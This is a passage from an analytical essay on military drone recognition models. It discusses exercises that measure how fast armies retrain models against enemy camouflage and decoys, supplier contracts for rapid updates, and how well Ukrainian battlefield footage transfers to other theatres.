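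Exercises can produce new data. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that realistic tests of Air Force AI can reveal conditions that make a model perform worse, prompting engineers to retrain it. A Defense One article recommends giving deception kits to the units that play the enemy and including fake targets in every major American exercise. DARPA's SABER will do something similar on a small scale.

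Military exercises seldom seem to measure how quickly defenders respond to a new deception. The US Marines' exercise against an AI surveillance system, for instance, had no second round. A better exercise would last two weeks. On the first Monday, the opposing force would choose any paint, nets or decoys, and umpires would record when the defenders noticed, when their engineers had enough pictures to correct the model, and when the corrected model was on the drones. The opposing force would then try again. This would measure the army's actual response time, which testing on stored pictures cannot do.

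Fast updating requires the supplier's cooperation, which depends on the contract. If an army buys 1,000 drones with a fixed model, the maker doesn't have to retrain the model and might need a formal contract amendment before changing anything. Under a contract suited to fast updating, the army would have to pay a team to stay available even in quiet months, or the supplier would move its engineers to other work. The contract would also set a maximum response time and let the army give the model and its training code to another company.

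Governments have published very little about contracts like this for recognition models. Latvia's idea of subscribing to Ukrainian drone expertise is similar, but it is only a politician's proposal. Molloy argues that long, capital-intensive purchasing is badly suited to drones. Asia Times quotes a complaint that many Western systems reach Ukraine unprepared for jamming and the loss of satellite navigation. If suppliers haven't prepared for such well-known problems, it seems unlikely that many have planned for weekly changes of paint.

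### Does Ukrainian footage prepare a model for other places?

The footage is most useful to countries that might fight Russia on similar ground. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that it shows tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Russian trucks, and many of the fields and treelines behind them, would look much the same in Poland or Lithuania as they do near Kharkiv.

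Even there, engineers would have to be careful with the labels. Several NATO members still operate Soviet-designed vehicles, so a model that treats these as likely enemies could endanger an ally.

Pictures of Shaheds from Ukraine should be useful in the Gulf, where Iran uses the same family of drones. But Vorobiov's interceptors failed on a familiar Shahed when it flew low over a forest instead of high against the sky, and a change of background to desert or open sea could easily cause the same problem.

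The footage would contain few of the ships, landing craft and Chinese vehicles that would matter most in a war over Taiwan. It would still help engineers, because a network that has learned to find wheels, tracks and turrets in blurred aerial video probably needs fewer new pictures to learn to recognize another type of vehicle. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many fewer it needs.

An army could run that test cheaply by training one model on Ukrainian footage and another on public pictures, then trying both on a few hundred drone images of vehicles at its own ranges. If the Ukrainian footage helped only with vehicles that also appear in Ukraine, the army would know to spend its money on filming other equipment.

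Engineers with no battlefield footage might collect pictures from social media, but some of those could be fake. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) reports that a widely shared video of an inflatable Iranian tank was an AI fake. A model trained on such videos could learn to recognise decoys that don't exist.

### Is the organisation worth more than the model?

Supporters of fast updating can accept most of these objections and still argue that, because models go out of date, the lasting asset is a group of people who know how to notice a failure, find the right pictures, retrain, test and deliver. Molloy makes a broader version of this argument about drones, concluding that countries that adopt a faster cycle of innovation will be best placed to compete. She also warns that each country has to adapt the lessons to its own circumstances.

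The history of Avengers supports this reply. After the team's models for roadside cameras fell out of use, it built a new dataset for drones. An army with the same skills could presumably build one for ships or desert vehicles.

Ukraine had to build such organisations during the war, which took time that another country might not get. Vorobiov prepared to lead an air-defence platoon by watching YouTube videos about Stinger missiles. Three and a half years later he was in charge of training for about 5,000 people. A country that expects a short war would need its people in place on the first day, and would have to pay for them through years when they had no enemy to respond to. Even then, the first drones it launched would carry a model made before the war began.

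People can also ignore good evidence. About a year before the panel, Vorobiov attended a meeting of air-defence chiefs from Ukraine's army corps, most of them colonels. A senior officer asked who believed that interceptor drones could bring down Shaheds, and only Vorobiov said yes, although interceptors had already been destroying other Russian drones for a year. Officers in a peacetime army would have much less evidence than those colonels did.
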